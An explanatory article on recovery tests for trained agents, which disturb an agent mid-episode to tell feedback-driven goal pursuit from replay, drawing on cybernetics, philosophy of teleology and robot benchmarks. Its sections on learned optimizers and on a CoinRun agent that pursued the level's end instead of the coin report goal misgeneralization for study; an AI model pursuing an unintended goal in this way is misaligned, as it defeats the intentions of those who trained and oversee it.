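# Knocking trained agents off course: recovery from disturbances as evidence of goal pursuit

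## Policies, feedback and replay

In a recovery test, an experimenter disturbs a trained agent (such as a game-playing program or a robot controller) partway through its task, for instance by moving it, and records whether it still reaches its target. The test is meant to show what kind of process produced the agent's earlier successes. Two agents may reach a target equally often even though only one of them uses what it observes along the way. The other may be repeating a fixed series of movements that happened to work in training, and it would make the same movements if someone covered its camera.

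Home heating can work in the same two ways. A boiler on a timer burns for an hour each morning whatever the weather, while a boiler on a thermostat burns until the room is warm. In a week of steady weather, the two may heat the room equally well. If somebody leaves a window open, only the boiler on the thermostat burns longer.

The state is the full situation at one moment, or as much of it as affects what happens next, such as the angles of a robot's joints and the position of the cup it is reaching for. An observation is the information about the state that the agent receives, often a camera image, and it may be incomplete. An action is what the agent does at one time step. An episode is a single attempt at the task, from a starting state until the agent succeeds or time runs out, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. The policy, usually written π, is the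 trained rule that turns what the agent observes into its next action.

Most of the policies relevant here are trained by reinforcement learning or behavioral cloning. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Behavioral cloning uses supervised learning, without a reward, to train the policy to copy the actions in expert demonstrations. *RB2* (2022), a benchmark for robot manipulation, describes a simple version in which each demonstration is split into pairs (o_t, a_t) of an observation and the expert's action. The policy π is then trained to minimize ‖π(o_t) − a_t‖₁, the summed absolute difference between its action and the expert's. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, call behavioral cloning a foundational technique for large-scale robotic control.

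Neither training signal depends on how the policy produces its actions. An agent gets the same reward for reaching the target whether it steered there or ran through a routine, and a copied action matches the expert's regardless of which input feature produced it. So we can't tell from the training method whether a policy uses feedback or replays a routine.

### Why undisturbed success does not separate them

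In open-loop replay, an agent carries out a fixed sequence of actions a_1, …, a_T without using new observations. In closed-loop control, it chooses each action from the current observation, a_t = π(o_t), so a deviation at one step can change the next action.

In a deterministic environment, the present state and action determine the next state by a fixed rule, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t). If a closed-loop policy reaches the target from the starting state s_1, we can record its actions, reset the environment to s_1 and replay them. The first state and action are the same as before, so the second state is too. The second action is also the same, so the third state is too, and so on. The replay therefore passes through every state the policy passed through and reaches the target at the same step.

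Therefore, a replay can exactly reproduce any undisturbed success of a feedback policy in such an environment. Success has probability 1 whether the agent uses feedback or replay, so observing it gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis. Repeating the run does not help, because every run from s_1 follows the same trajectory.

Real simulators only approximate this. *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot-hand manipulation, tested how closely by replaying 4,112 recorded demonstrations across 30 tasks. Each replay restored the demonstration's starting state in the same build of the simulator and executed the recorded actions without feedback. The replay succeeded in 3,222 cases, or 78%. The success rate was 98% for opening and closing things, 74% for scooping and pouring, and 65% for insertion and assembly. *DexArena* attributes the differences to motions with a lot of contact being more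 sensitive to small differences in state or simulation. That seems right, so a replay can sometimes fail even when nobody disturbs it. But these were demanding tasks for a robot hand, and on most of them replay without feedback still worked most of the time. A policy that opened simulated drawers 98% of the time from a starting state it had encountered before would therefore have done no more than a recording could.

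Varying the starting state can rule out replay of a single memorized sequence, because one sequence cannot fit many different starts. An agent that succeeds from all of them must use at least its first observation, but it may use no others. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of methods for learning from demonstrations, defines an open-loop policy as one that determines its behavior from the initial input alone. Such a policy can make a new plan for each start and then follow it regardless of what happens, so varied starts do not expose it. To detect it, an experimenter has to change something after the plan is made, by interfering in the middle of an episode.

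A policy can have the form a_t = π(o_t) and still amount to a replay. If the observation includes a step counter, for example, the policy could ignore everything but the counter and output a fixed sequence of actions. It would then receive an observation at every step but never correct for a disturbance.

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) converted trained networks with memory into finite-state machines and found the decision points, where the machine's next state depended on the observation. They then forced the machine to take one branch at a decision point and checked whether the score fell. In seven deterministic Atari games, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, leaving a machine whose next state never depended on the observation. Two decision points remained in CartPole, in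 which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart from a randomized start. In Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a simulated craft, 184 or 230 remained, depending on how finely the researchers had divided up the network's inputs.

Their analogy is a driver who chooses between two equally good routes to a store by whether the temperature is an odd or an even number. The driver's choice depends on an observation, but the trip would succeed either way. Showing that an agent's actions vary with its input therefore doesn't show that its success depends on that input. The pruned machine, however, is a modified copy of the network. It shows that observations were unnecessary on the usual course, but it doesn't show what the original network would do if something knocked it off that course.

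### An agent on a line

In a simple example of the difference, an agent starts at position 0 on a line, has its target at 10, and can move at most one unit per step. The replay agent takes ten steps forward, then stops because it has no actions left. The feedback agent observes its position and steps forward if it is below 10, steps back if it is above 10, and stays still if it is at 10. If nothing disturbs them, both agents occupy the same position at every step and reach 10 on step 10.

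Now the experimenter pushes each agent back three units after step 5, from 5 to 2. The replay agent has five forward steps left and ends at 7. The feedback agent also takes five forward steps, since 10 is still ahead of it, and is at 7 after step 10. The two agents behave identically until step 11, when the replay agent stays put and the feedback agent moves to 8. The feedback agent reaches 10 at step 13.

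The result of the test thus depends on how long the episode lasts. If the experimenter stops it before step 13, both agents have failed, and a feedback rule that works perfectly gets the same score as a recording. From step 13 on, only the feedback rule succeeds. Researchers normally include a time limit in their definition of success. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a benchmark for robot policies that follow written instructions, defines a policy's score as its probability of satisfying the task within H steps. On the line, H = 10 is just enough for an undisturbed run at full speed, so it leaves no steps for recovering from a disturbance.

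The replay agent's final position is the sum of its actions plus the displacement from the push, 10 − 3 = 7, and nothing later in the episode cancels the −3. The feedback agent moves one unit closer to 10 at every step until it gets there, however large the push was. A push back of d units adds d steps to its episode.

The direction of the push also matters. If the experimenter had pushed the agents forward three units, from 5 to 8, both would have reached 10 at step 7. The feedback agent would have stopped there, while the replay agent would have continued to 13. Whether the replay agent succeeded would depend on the scoring rule. *DexArena*, for example, counted a replay as successful if the success condition became true at any step, and the replay agent would pass under that rule. An agent that always steps forward would also pass the original test, reaching 10 at step 13, provided the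 episode ends on arrival. The example separates the feedback and replay agents cleanly because the list has exactly ten actions and nothing on the line draws an agent toward 10 the way gravity draws a marble to the bottom of a bowl.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) reports a similar comparison with learning agents in a grid world, a floor of square cells, where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after every step. One agent received its position throughout. The other received only the starting and end states, so it had less and less information about where it was as the pushes added up. Each agent was scored by roughly how many different places it could reliably reach. In an open grid of size 10, with ten steps allowed, the score was 3.7 without feedback and 12.6 with it. Doubling the number of steps raised the first score to only 4.1 and the second to 15.1. In the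 largest layout, four connected rooms with 25 steps allowed, the scores were 4.7 and 45.9. As on the line, extra steps help an agent much more if it can use them to correct its course. However, these pushes were part of the environment and came at every step, whereas in a recovery test the experimenter disturbs an agent that may never have been disturbed before.

### Feedback comes in degrees

The two agents described so far are extremes, and many systems fall between them. *Cost-Effective Sensing During Plan Execution* describes a continuum of strategies, from sensing the world after every action to never sensing it, and argues that when sensing uses time or resources, the best strategy is probably somewhere in the middle.

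Hansen, Barto and Zilberstein, in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control*, worked out when a simulated robot on a grid of 20 cells should check its position. The robot loses 4 points for each move and 1 for each look at its position, and it earns 100 for stopping in the goal cell. A move goes as intended with probability 0.8. Otherwise the robot slips to one side or does not move. Between looks, it knows only the last position it observed and the moves it has made since, so it quickly becomes less certain where it is. The chance that three moves in a row all go as intended is 0.8³, about 51%, and for five moves it is about 33%. Under the best policy, the number of moves the robot makes before looking again depends on its last observed position. It makes two from some cells and four from others.

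Suppose the agent on the line observes its position only once every ten steps and plans ten moves each time. At the start it observes 0 and plans ten forward steps. The push after step 5 doesn't change the plan, so the agent is at 7 after step 10. It then looks again and reaches 10 at step 13, the same step as the agent that looks at every step. The two match only because of when the push came. Suppose the experimenter skips that push and instead pushes the agent back three units after step 12, when it is already on the target. The agent that looks at every step is back at 10 by step 15. The other has already planned to stay still for ten steps, so it waits at 7 until step 20 and gets back to 10 at step 23.

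| Agent | Pushed back 3 after step 5: reaches 10 at | Pushed back 3 after step 12: back at 10 at |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at every step | step 13 | step 15 |
| Looks at every tenth step | step 13 | step 23 |
| Uses only its own past actions | never | never |
| Replays ten forward steps | never | never |

The third row includes agents that choose each action afresh but base it only on the actions they have already taken. On the line, such an agent might step forward until it has taken ten forward steps and then stop. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) tested a more elaborate version on simulated bodies that learn to walk and run. The first 15 actions of each episode used feedback, and after that a sequence model produced every action from the actions before it. Those 15 actions carry some indirect information about how the episode began but none about a push at step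 20, so the model would continue as if the push had not happened. Disturbances therefore cannot be used to distinguish such an agent from one that replays a stored list.

A system may also use feedback at one level and not at another, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* points out. In *VLCP* (2026), a model that takes in images and text writes a short control program for a robot arm. The standard version looks at the scene again every 50 steps and rewrites the program, while the comparison version writes it only once, at the start. The fixed program still reacts at every step, so it is not a blind replay, but success fell to 3.5% overall, around a tenth of the rewriting version's rate. The fixed program could adjust the arm's movements within a plan but could not replace the plan. Tests on the same robot would therefore lead to different conclusions depending on whether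 a push called for a small adjustment or a new plan.

More frequent observation does not always improve an agent's performance, either. Park and Levine compared cloned policies that chose one action at a time with policies that chose 25 at once and carried them all out before observing again (the number carried out is the policy's execution horizon). On two simulated manipulation tasks with no disturbances, the policies that observed at every step failed almost completely, while those that observed once every 25 steps did far better. A shortage of demonstrations cannot explain the failure, because the researchers supplied a continuous stream of new ones.

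## What a return to the target is taken to show

Suppose an experimenter pushes an agent off course in a different way in each of twenty episodes, and it reaches the target every time. Twenty different sequences of movements would be unlikely to end in the same place if the target had no influence on them, so it seems reasonable to conclude that the agent was steering toward it. Scientists and philosophers made this argument about animals and machines long before anyone trained a neural network to play a game. The main objection, which is almost as old, is that a marble in a bowl also comes back when someone pushes it, and the marble isn't pursuing a goal.

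### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argued that scientists could study purpose from the outside, by relating what an object does to what happens around it. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of negative feedback.

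Under negative feedback, how far an object is from its goal controls what it does next. A torpedo that homes in on a ship works this way. A clock does not, because its hands move in an orderly way but toward no particular final state. Rosenblueth and colleagues don't consider the clock's movement purposeful, even though someone designed the clock for a purpose.

They also counted a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, although the strike is probably too fast for the snake to correct. Nerve signals would not have time to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. In their view, a signal from the goal has to direct purposeful behavior at some point, which can be before the movement starts. An experimenter who moved the frog in mid-strike would therefore see the snake miss, even though it had been aiming at the frog.

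Feedback can even cause a miss. Imagine that the agent on the line, with its target at 10, can now move any distance in one step and corrects its error in proportion to its size:

x_{t+1} = x_t + k(10 − x_t)

If an agent corrects by k times its error at each step, the error is multiplied by 1 − k. With k = 0.5, the error halves every time. With k = 2.5, an error of 3 becomes −4.5, then 6.75, then about −10. The agent swings ever more widely even though it uses feedback at every step. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this kind of overshooting to that seen in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouth, until the water spills.

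### Persistence, and the marble in the bowl

G. Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directedness for both organisms and machines without mentioning minds. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes the two properties at the center of Nagel's account. Plasticity means that the system can reach its goal by different paths and from different starting points. Persistence means that it keeps heading for the goal despite outside disturbances, by making internal adjustments to compensate. Varying an agent's starting state tests plasticity, and pushing it off course in the middle of an episode tests persistence.

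Nagel's standard example was the water content of human blood, which stays near 90%. When it rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it. Tugby, in *Teleology*, sets out the general form. A system with parts A, B and C is in a goal state G, and a change in A would take it out of G if B and C stayed the same. The system is directed toward G if B and C change in ways that keep it in G or bring it back. Goal-directedness comes in degrees, because a system may be able to compensate for many such changes or only a few. Tugby points out that researchers can test all of this without knowing the mechanism, which is also the appeal of recovery tests.

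A marble in a bowl also passes this test, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns if someone flicks it away. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem and reviews several attempts to solve it. Nagel required the variables that govern the system to be independent of each other, which excludes the marble and a plain pendulum. But a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature has two independent variables and is no more goal-directed than a plain one. Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't help either, because a magnet placed under a steel pendulum bob adds a second force.

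Nagel also proposed that the balance between disturbance and correction must depend on how the system is built, not just on the laws of nature. A steam engine, for example, loses its steady speed if someone disconnects the governor that regulates it. Bedau replies that a marble in a bowl meets this condition too, since it stops returning to the bottom if someone shatters the bowl.

Bedau concludes that no condition on a system's dynamics can define goal-directedness, and that a system is goal-directed only if its behavior is good for something, as finding grubs is good for a woodpecker. This may be a sound account of purpose, but it is little use in a recovery test, because the experimenter wants to know what process brought the agent back, and that process is the same whether or not anyone benefits.

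Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the marble because they reserved purpose for objects that supply the energy for their own behavior. But a motorized robot supplies its own energy even when it runs through a fixed routine, so this criterion doesn't help with trained agents. Tugby suggests that we could accept the marble as goal-directed to a low degree. In a passage reproduced in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel recalled that physicists before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and he left open whether the modern distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis.

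### Flint's optimizing systems

In the 2020 essay *The Ground of Optimization*, the AI safety researcher Alex Flint defined optimizing systems in a way that includes systems like the marble. An optimizing system tends to move from anywhere in a large set of configurations (complete arrangements of its parts), called the basin of attraction, into a smaller set, called the target configuration set. It must also keep this tendency when something disturbs it along the way.

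Flint's first example is a program that calculates the square root of 2 by minimizing (x² − 2)². It starts from a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to make that expression smaller. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and reaches the same answer, though perhaps after more steps. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if their data were changed mid-run.

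Flint includes every number the computer can represent in this program's basin, which is too broad. The function has a second minimum at −√2, and if someone changes the program's guess to −1, it will converge there instead of to √2. A large enough disturbance can push a system out of its basin.

A team building a house also counts. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders replace them the next day. A growing tree counts too. Cutting off branches changes its final shape, but the tree still reaches the target set, which contains every shape of fully grown tree. Billiard balls in motion do not count, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not count either, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge.

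Flint counts a ball rolling into a valley as a weak case of an optimizing system. The ball returns after a push, but a barrier on the slope stops it, and it no longer rolls if someone turns it into a cube. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift it over the barrier. Flint calls the system with the robot more robust because it can withstand more kinds of disturbance, and treats the difference between the two systems as one of degree.

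Flint also asks whether a tiny physical change could give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells in the robot might make it carry the ball to the top of the valley, whereas no equally small change would make the ball roll there by itself.

On the line, the replay agent has a much smaller basin than the feedback agent. A configuration consists of the agent's position, from 0 to 10, and the number of steps it has taken, also from 0 to 10, so there are 121 configurations. The replay agent ends at 10 only from the 11 in which its position equals its step count. An undisturbed run visits only those 11, and a push after step 5 moves the agent to one of the others. The feedback agent ends at 10 from all 121, because its step count makes no difference.

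When a disturbed agent returns to its target, the agent and its environment together behave as an optimizing system in Flint's sense, at least for disturbances of that kind and size. Flint deliberately doesn't ask how much of this is due to the agent. The definition applies to whole systems, and Flint argues that we often cannot divide them into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The tree, for example, has no such division. An experimenter testing a robot usually wants to make a claim about the robot itself, and the definition is too broad to support one.

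Readers of the essay also pointed out that the definition lets an observer choose any target set. When one end of a metal bar is hot, the temperature evens out along the bar, and it does so again if someone reheats one end. So the bar qualifies as an optimizing system if the observer chooses an even temperature as the target set. The problem is smaller in a recovery test, where the experimenter has normally named the target before the first push.

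### Optimizers that search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) take nearly the opposite approach in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Whether a system is an optimizer thus depends on the algorithm it runs, so its behavior alone is not enough to tell.

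Their example of a non-optimizer, a bottle cap, comes from Daniel Filan, who credits it to Abram Demski. Filan was objecting to definitions under which a system optimizes something if there is much more of it than there would be without the system. Far more water stays in a bottle with a cap than without one, yet the cap is only a rigid object that someone designed for the job. Filan's second example was the human liver. A person without a liver would earn very little, but it would be absurd to say the liver optimizes a bank balance.

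Flint replied that the bottle cap isn't an optimizing system either. Its target set, with all the water inside the bottle, is no smaller than its basin. If someone moves a water molecule outside, the molecule has no tendency to go back in. This reply works for ordinary caps, but one reader imagined a cap that let water molecules in and not out, so that all the water in a sealed room would eventually collect in the bottle. Flint's definition seems to include that cap, although it doesn't search for or represent anything.

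Filan's later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, offers the opposite kind of counterexample to the same definitions. A fairly good Go player is thinking hard about how to win, unaware that a champion is standing behind them, ready to take over if they vanish or start playing badly. The player is plainly trying to win, but removing them would make their side more likely to win. Filan thinks Flint's definition gets this case right, though perhaps only if the opponent is weak enough.

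The Go example also applies to recovery tests. The agent may have been correcting the disturbance throughout, even if the system would have returned to the target without its corrections.

A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. A thermostat compensates for an open window without searching. A robot that searches a thousand plans for the best one and then carries it out with its camera off won't recover from a push. Recovery is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. They assumed that a system that searches will pursue a coherent objective, but noted that search might turn out to be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

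### Four explanations of a successful return

A disturbed agent might return because the physical system undoes the push by itself, which is passive stability. Suppose the state of a system follows

x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 5

where the 5 is the agent's action, the same at every step. The system rests at 10, since half of 10 plus 5 is 10. A push of 3 takes it to 13. After one step it is at 11.5, then 10.75, 10.375, 10.19 and 10.09. The deviation has shrunk from 3 to 0.09 in five steps, while the agent has done nothing but output 5. A recording of its actions would have done equally well.

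More generally, if x_{t+1} = cx_t + a with a constant action a, each step multiplies the deviation by c. With c = 1 the deviation stays the same, which is why the replay agent on the line ended three units short. With c = 1.2, a deviation of 3 grows to about 7.5 in five steps, much as a pole balanced on end falls further the more it leans. A return to the target when c = 1.2 is much better evidence of correction, because the deviation would otherwise have grown.

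The same equation also describes an agent that corrects its error. Setting k = 0.5 in the earlier proportional rule, x_{t+1} = x_t + k(10 − x_t), gives x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 5. An agent that observes its position and halves its error at each step therefore follows exactly the same path as an agent that always outputs 5 in a passively stable system. No amount of position data could distinguish the two. The experimenter has to know something else, such as what actions the agent took or how the system behaves when recorded actions are replayed in place of the agent.

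In the remaining explanations, the agent itself makes the corrections. A policy may have learned what to do in states like the one after the push because it often visited similar states in training. On the line, the policy could be a table with "go forward" for each position from 2 to 9 and "stay still" for 10. An agent with this table would recover from a push back to 2. If training never took it beyond 10, the table would have no entry for 14, and what the agent did there would be a matter of luck. An agent that works out which side of the target it is on would return from either 2 or 14. It uses feedback to move toward the target but doesn't search. An agent that searches would predict where several sequences of moves would lead and choose the best.

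| Explanation | What brings the agent back | Where it would be likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Passive stability | The physics of the system | A push beyond the range that the physics undoes |
| Corrections learned from similar training states | Actions the policy learned for states like the one after the push | A push into states unlike those in training |
| Feedback toward a target without search | A rule that reduces the distance to the target | An obstacle that forces the agent to move away from the target first |
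| Feedback guided by search | A comparison of the predicted results of several plans | A change that makes the agent's predictions wrong |

The last column suggests only a rough way to separate the explanations. A detour around an obstacle, for example, can be misleading evidence of search. Okasha describes Portia spiders, which make long detours while hunting and lose sight of their prey along the way. They appear to study the terrain before they set off, as if planning a route. Experiments showed that the spider follows a simple rule at each moment, based on whether it can see horizontal lines, and that this rule leads it along the most direct path. An experimenter who knew only that the spiders got around obstacles would have credited them with planning.

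More than one of these explanations can also be true at once. A walking robot's body may damp small pushes, its learned responses may correct for medium ones, and it may have no way to recover from large ones. Experimenters therefore need control runs, such as replaying the original actions after the same push, before they can credit the agent with the return.

### Which target?

Even if the agent made the correction, its return does not show what it was aiming for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and the two never differ in training. Its choice in a maze with blue doors and some red objects would show which it had learned.

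Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found a real case of an agent using its skill to reach the wrong place. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and went on to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often.

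If a recovery test had dragged this agent back to the left halfway through an ordinary level, it would presumably have run right again and collected the coin. An agent pursuing the coin would have done the same, and so would one pursuing only the end of the level. Repeating the push would not help distinguish the two targets, because each push moves the agent but leaves the coin at the end of the level. An experimenter has to move one target without the other.

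Biologists have the same problem with plankton that change their depth over the day. In an example from the philosopher Larry Wright that Okasha discusses, the plankton keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can confirm with artificial lamps. Wright thought the benefit was a steady oxygen supply, while Okasha thinks they are more likely avoiding predators. Light, oxygen and predators vary together in a lake, so pushing the plankton up or down and watching them return would not show which they respond to.

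Okasha describes a different kind of test, by Anthony Dickinson, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food and the experimenters then make the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, Dickinson counts the behavior as habit. A rat carried to the other end of the cage might walk back and press the lever out of habit, so its return would not show that it still wanted the food.

Okasha concludes that, in general, many different goals could explain the same behavior. Okasha thinks it is more promising to look for an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the behavior. This is at least practical for trained agents, since researchers can record and alter everything inside the network.

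### When an agent does not return

The opposite inference, that an agent has no goal because it fails to reach it, is weaker still. Okasha gives the example of a salmon heading for its birth stream, which has dried up. The salmon will never arrive, but we can still sensibly describe it as trying to. Tugby considers this kind of failure the most serious problem for accounts like Nagel's. If being goal-directed means reliably reaching the goal, it's hard to explain how anything could pursue a goal and fail.

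A trained agent may fail to return to its target even if it was pursuing it. The episode may end too soon, or the agent's corrections may overshoot. The push may have left it somewhere it physically cannot get back from, or changed something its camera doesn't show. An agent can also withstand one kind of disturbance and not another. Flint's example is a self-driving car that copes with being moved to another street but not with changes to the memory that holds its code. People also give up or change their minds, as Okasha notes, and nobody concludes that they never had the goal.

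A failure to return can be weaker evidence than a return. Suppose an agent that pursues the target but controls its body badly returns after 60% of pushes, while a replay returns by luck after 5%. One return is then twelve times as likely from the agent as from the replay, while one failure is only about 2.4 times as likely from the replay (95% against 40%). Ten failures in a row, if independent, would favor the replay by more than 5,000 to 1. Repeated failure can therefore be strong evidence, but only against an agent with that much skill. An agent that had the goal but almost no ability to correct its course would also return about 5% of the time, and no number of failures could distinguish it from the replay. To tell those two apart, researchers have to look inside the policy, as they did with models of taxi routes that carried a signal of the destination even when they failed to get there.

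## How disturbances are applied and recovery is scored

The same agent can pass one recovery test and fail another, because the outcome depends on what the experimenter disturbs, when and by how much, and on what counts as recovery.

### What the experimenter disturbs

The most direct disturbance is to move the agent, which an experimenter can do in a simulator by overwriting its position. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, shifted the robot's gripper sideways in some episodes and moved an object involved in the task in others. Both disturbances change the distance between gripper and object, but a policy that ignored its camera could correct only for a shift of the gripper, which sensors in the arm's joints register.

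An experimenter can also interfere with the agent's actions. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of recovery in robot policies, added random numbers to the arm's movement commands during the first 150 steps, after the policy had chosen each action and before the robot carried it out. Other researchers make a game randomly repeat the agent's previous action, or temporarily replace the agent's actions with random ones or those of a different agent.

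Disturbing an agent's actions uses up time steps as well as changing its position. Suppose the agent starts at 0 on the line, with its target at 10, and the experimenter reverses its sixth, seventh and eighth actions. The agent moves from 5 to 2, as it did after the earlier push of three units, but this time the move takes three steps. The replay agent has only two actions left, so it ends at 4 instead of the 7 it reached after the push. The feedback agent reaches 10 at step 16 instead of step 13.

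Many agents have a memory, which may hold past observations or a queue of planned actions. Erasing it is another kind of disturbance. If the experimenter resets the replay agent's step count after step 5, without moving the agent, it starts its list again and ends at 15. The feedback agent on the line has no memory, so it can't be disturbed this way.

Some tests clear the memory for convenience. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark that restarts robots in the middle of recorded failures, deletes stored observations and empties the action queue before handing over control. This gives every policy the same start, but it forces the policy to look at the scene immediately. The agent that looked only every tenth step was pushed off its target after step 12 and took until step 23 to get back. If the experimenter had emptied its queue when it was pushed, it would have been back at step 15, as fast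 as the agent that looks at every step.

### Timing, size and direction

The disturbance has to come after the first action, because an agent that plans only once, at the start, can still account for a different starting state. *Back to the Familiar Future* applied it at a random moment. *RoboStep* (2026), which trains robots with rewards for each step of a task, waited until the robot reached a chosen step and counted only the episodes in which it reached that step. Every counted episode therefore includes the disturbance, but the recovery rate leaves out attempts that failed earlier.

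The push must be larger than the margin the scoring rule allows. If any position within three units of 10 counted as success, the replay agent would pass by stopping at 7. *CARE* (2026), a method for correcting robots' mistakes, chose sizes by running policies undisturbed, estimating the distribution of their errors at each stage of the task, and drawing its test disturbances from that distribution. This is a good way to find out how often a robot would recover from its own errors, but it is less suited to finding out how the robot recovers, because passive stability and learned responses are most likely to fail after large pushes, which may be rare in ordinary runs. The test also needs pushes in several directions, to catch agents that always step forward.

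The goal must still be achievable after the disturbance. *Back to the Familiar Future* limited its disturbances so that the object remained visible and inside the robot's workspace. Li and colleagues tested achievability more directly by having four policies attempt the task five times each from every disturbed state. They kept the states that led to between 2 and 18 successes in the 20 attempts. This removes easy cases as well as impossible ones, so the resulting recovery rates don't measure how often a policy recovers in general.

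Selection can also distort comparisons between policies. Li and colleagues took many of their test states from failed runs. In one of their two simulators, policies recovered from 15–20% of the states from their own failed runs, while other policies recovered from 58–70% of those same states. Some of this gap comes from the selection, because a state was included only if the policy that produced it had already failed from there once.

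A policy can fail to reach a target because it has too little time, as well as because the target is too far away. Li and colleagues gave each policy its full number of steps again after the disturbance. *FailPoint-X* allowed 1,200 steps and also reported results at 600 and 1,800. Using several limits helps distinguish a policy that recovers slowly from one that doesn't recover.

### One push or a lasting change

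In a deterministic environment with the rule s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), a push changes the state s_t once without changing f. An experimenter can instead change f for the rest of the episode, for example by weakening a robot's motors. An agent may cope with one change but not the other.

Suppose the experimenter reverses the controls on the line after step 5, so that a forward action moves the agent back. The feedback agent observes that it is at 5, chooses forward and lands on 4. It keeps choosing forward, and so moves further from 10 until the episode ends. It uses feedback at every step, but its rule assumes that forward actions move it forward. To reach 10 it would have to learn how the controls now work, which is a different ability from recovering after a push.

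The timing of a change also affects how often a policy succeeds. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), another robot benchmark, compared changes made before an episode with similar changes made during it. A policy called LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when an object's target location was changed before the episode, but only 29.2% of the time when it moved during the episode. Camera changes had the opposite effect, with 6.3% success when the view was changed beforehand and 60.8% when it changed partway, probably because the robot had already done part of the task with a normal view. Results from altered starting conditions are therefore a poor substitute for results from disturbances in the middle of an episode.

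### Measures of recovery

The usual measure is the success rate. *RoboStep* disturbed N = 50 episodes per condition and calculated

recovery rate = (episodes that succeed within H steps of the disturbance) / N

With 50 episodes, a policy whose true rate is 50% will typically score about 7 percentage points above or below that by chance, so small differences between policies mean little.

The table applies several other, more detailed measures to the agents on the line after a push from 5 back to 2 at the end of step 5. For the last row, the agent earns one point for each step that it ends on the target.

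| Measure | Replay agent | Feedback agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success by step 10 | no | no |
| Success by step 13 | no | yes |
| Distance from target just after the push | 8 | 8 |
| Distance after step 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Distance after step 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Extra steps needed to arrive | never arrives | 3 |
| Reward from the push to step 20 | 0 | 8 |

Distance to the target over time can show that an agent was still approaching when the episode ended, which a success rate does not show. It can mislead when the agent has to go around an obstacle, because the right move may increase the distance. Extra steps can be counted only in episodes that succeed, so a policy that recovers only from easy pushes can average fewer extra steps than one that also recovers, slowly, from hard ones. Reward after the disturbance combines arrival and speed in one number, but in many games it also includes points unrelated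 to the target.

Some researchers instead measure the return to the earlier path, and some studies of computer-use agents check whether the agent restores an earlier state. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) timed how long a robot policy took after a disturbance until its predicted action was again within 1.5 standard deviations of the undisturbed trajectory at the same phase of the task. This is a poor test for replay, because a policy that only replays its usual actions would appear to recover at once, wherever the push had left the robot.

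Scoring recovery by return to the original path can give the opposite result from scoring it by arrival at the target. For example, two agents are crossing a room in a straight line from (0, 0) to (10, 0), moving up to one unit per step. When they reach (5, 0), the experimenter pushes both sideways to (5, 3) and gives them seven more steps. One heads directly for the target, √(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8 units away, and arrives on the sixth step, rejoining its old path only there. The other spends three steps walking back to (5, 0) and four walking toward the target, so it ends at (9, 0), one unit short. Only the second agent recovers if the score requires rejoining the path before the target, and only the first recovers if it requires reaching the target in time.

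### A score relative to replay

None of these measures says how much of the result is due to the agent. The following score is only an illustration, not an established measure, but it makes the comparison explicit:

score = 1 − d_agent / d_replay

Here d_agent is the agent's final distance from the target after a push, and d_replay is the final distance when a replay of the actions it took in an undisturbed run gets the same push. A score of 1 means the agent ended at the target, 0 means it ended as far away as the replay, and a negative score means it ended farther away.

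When the run on the line lasts 13 steps, the feedback agent ends at 10 and the replay at 7, so the score is 1 − 0/3 = 1. With 10 steps, both end at 7 and the score is 1 − 3/3 = 0. The score is 1/3 with 11 steps and 2/3 with 12. A low score may therefore mean only that the experimenter stopped the run too early.

The score can distinguish between two systems that followed identical paths earlier, one in which the physics halved any deviation and one in which the agent did. Five steps after a push of 3, both were about 0.09 from the target. If the physics makes the correction, a replay also ends about 0.09 away, so the score is 0. If the agent makes it, a replay stays 3 away, so the score is about 0.97.

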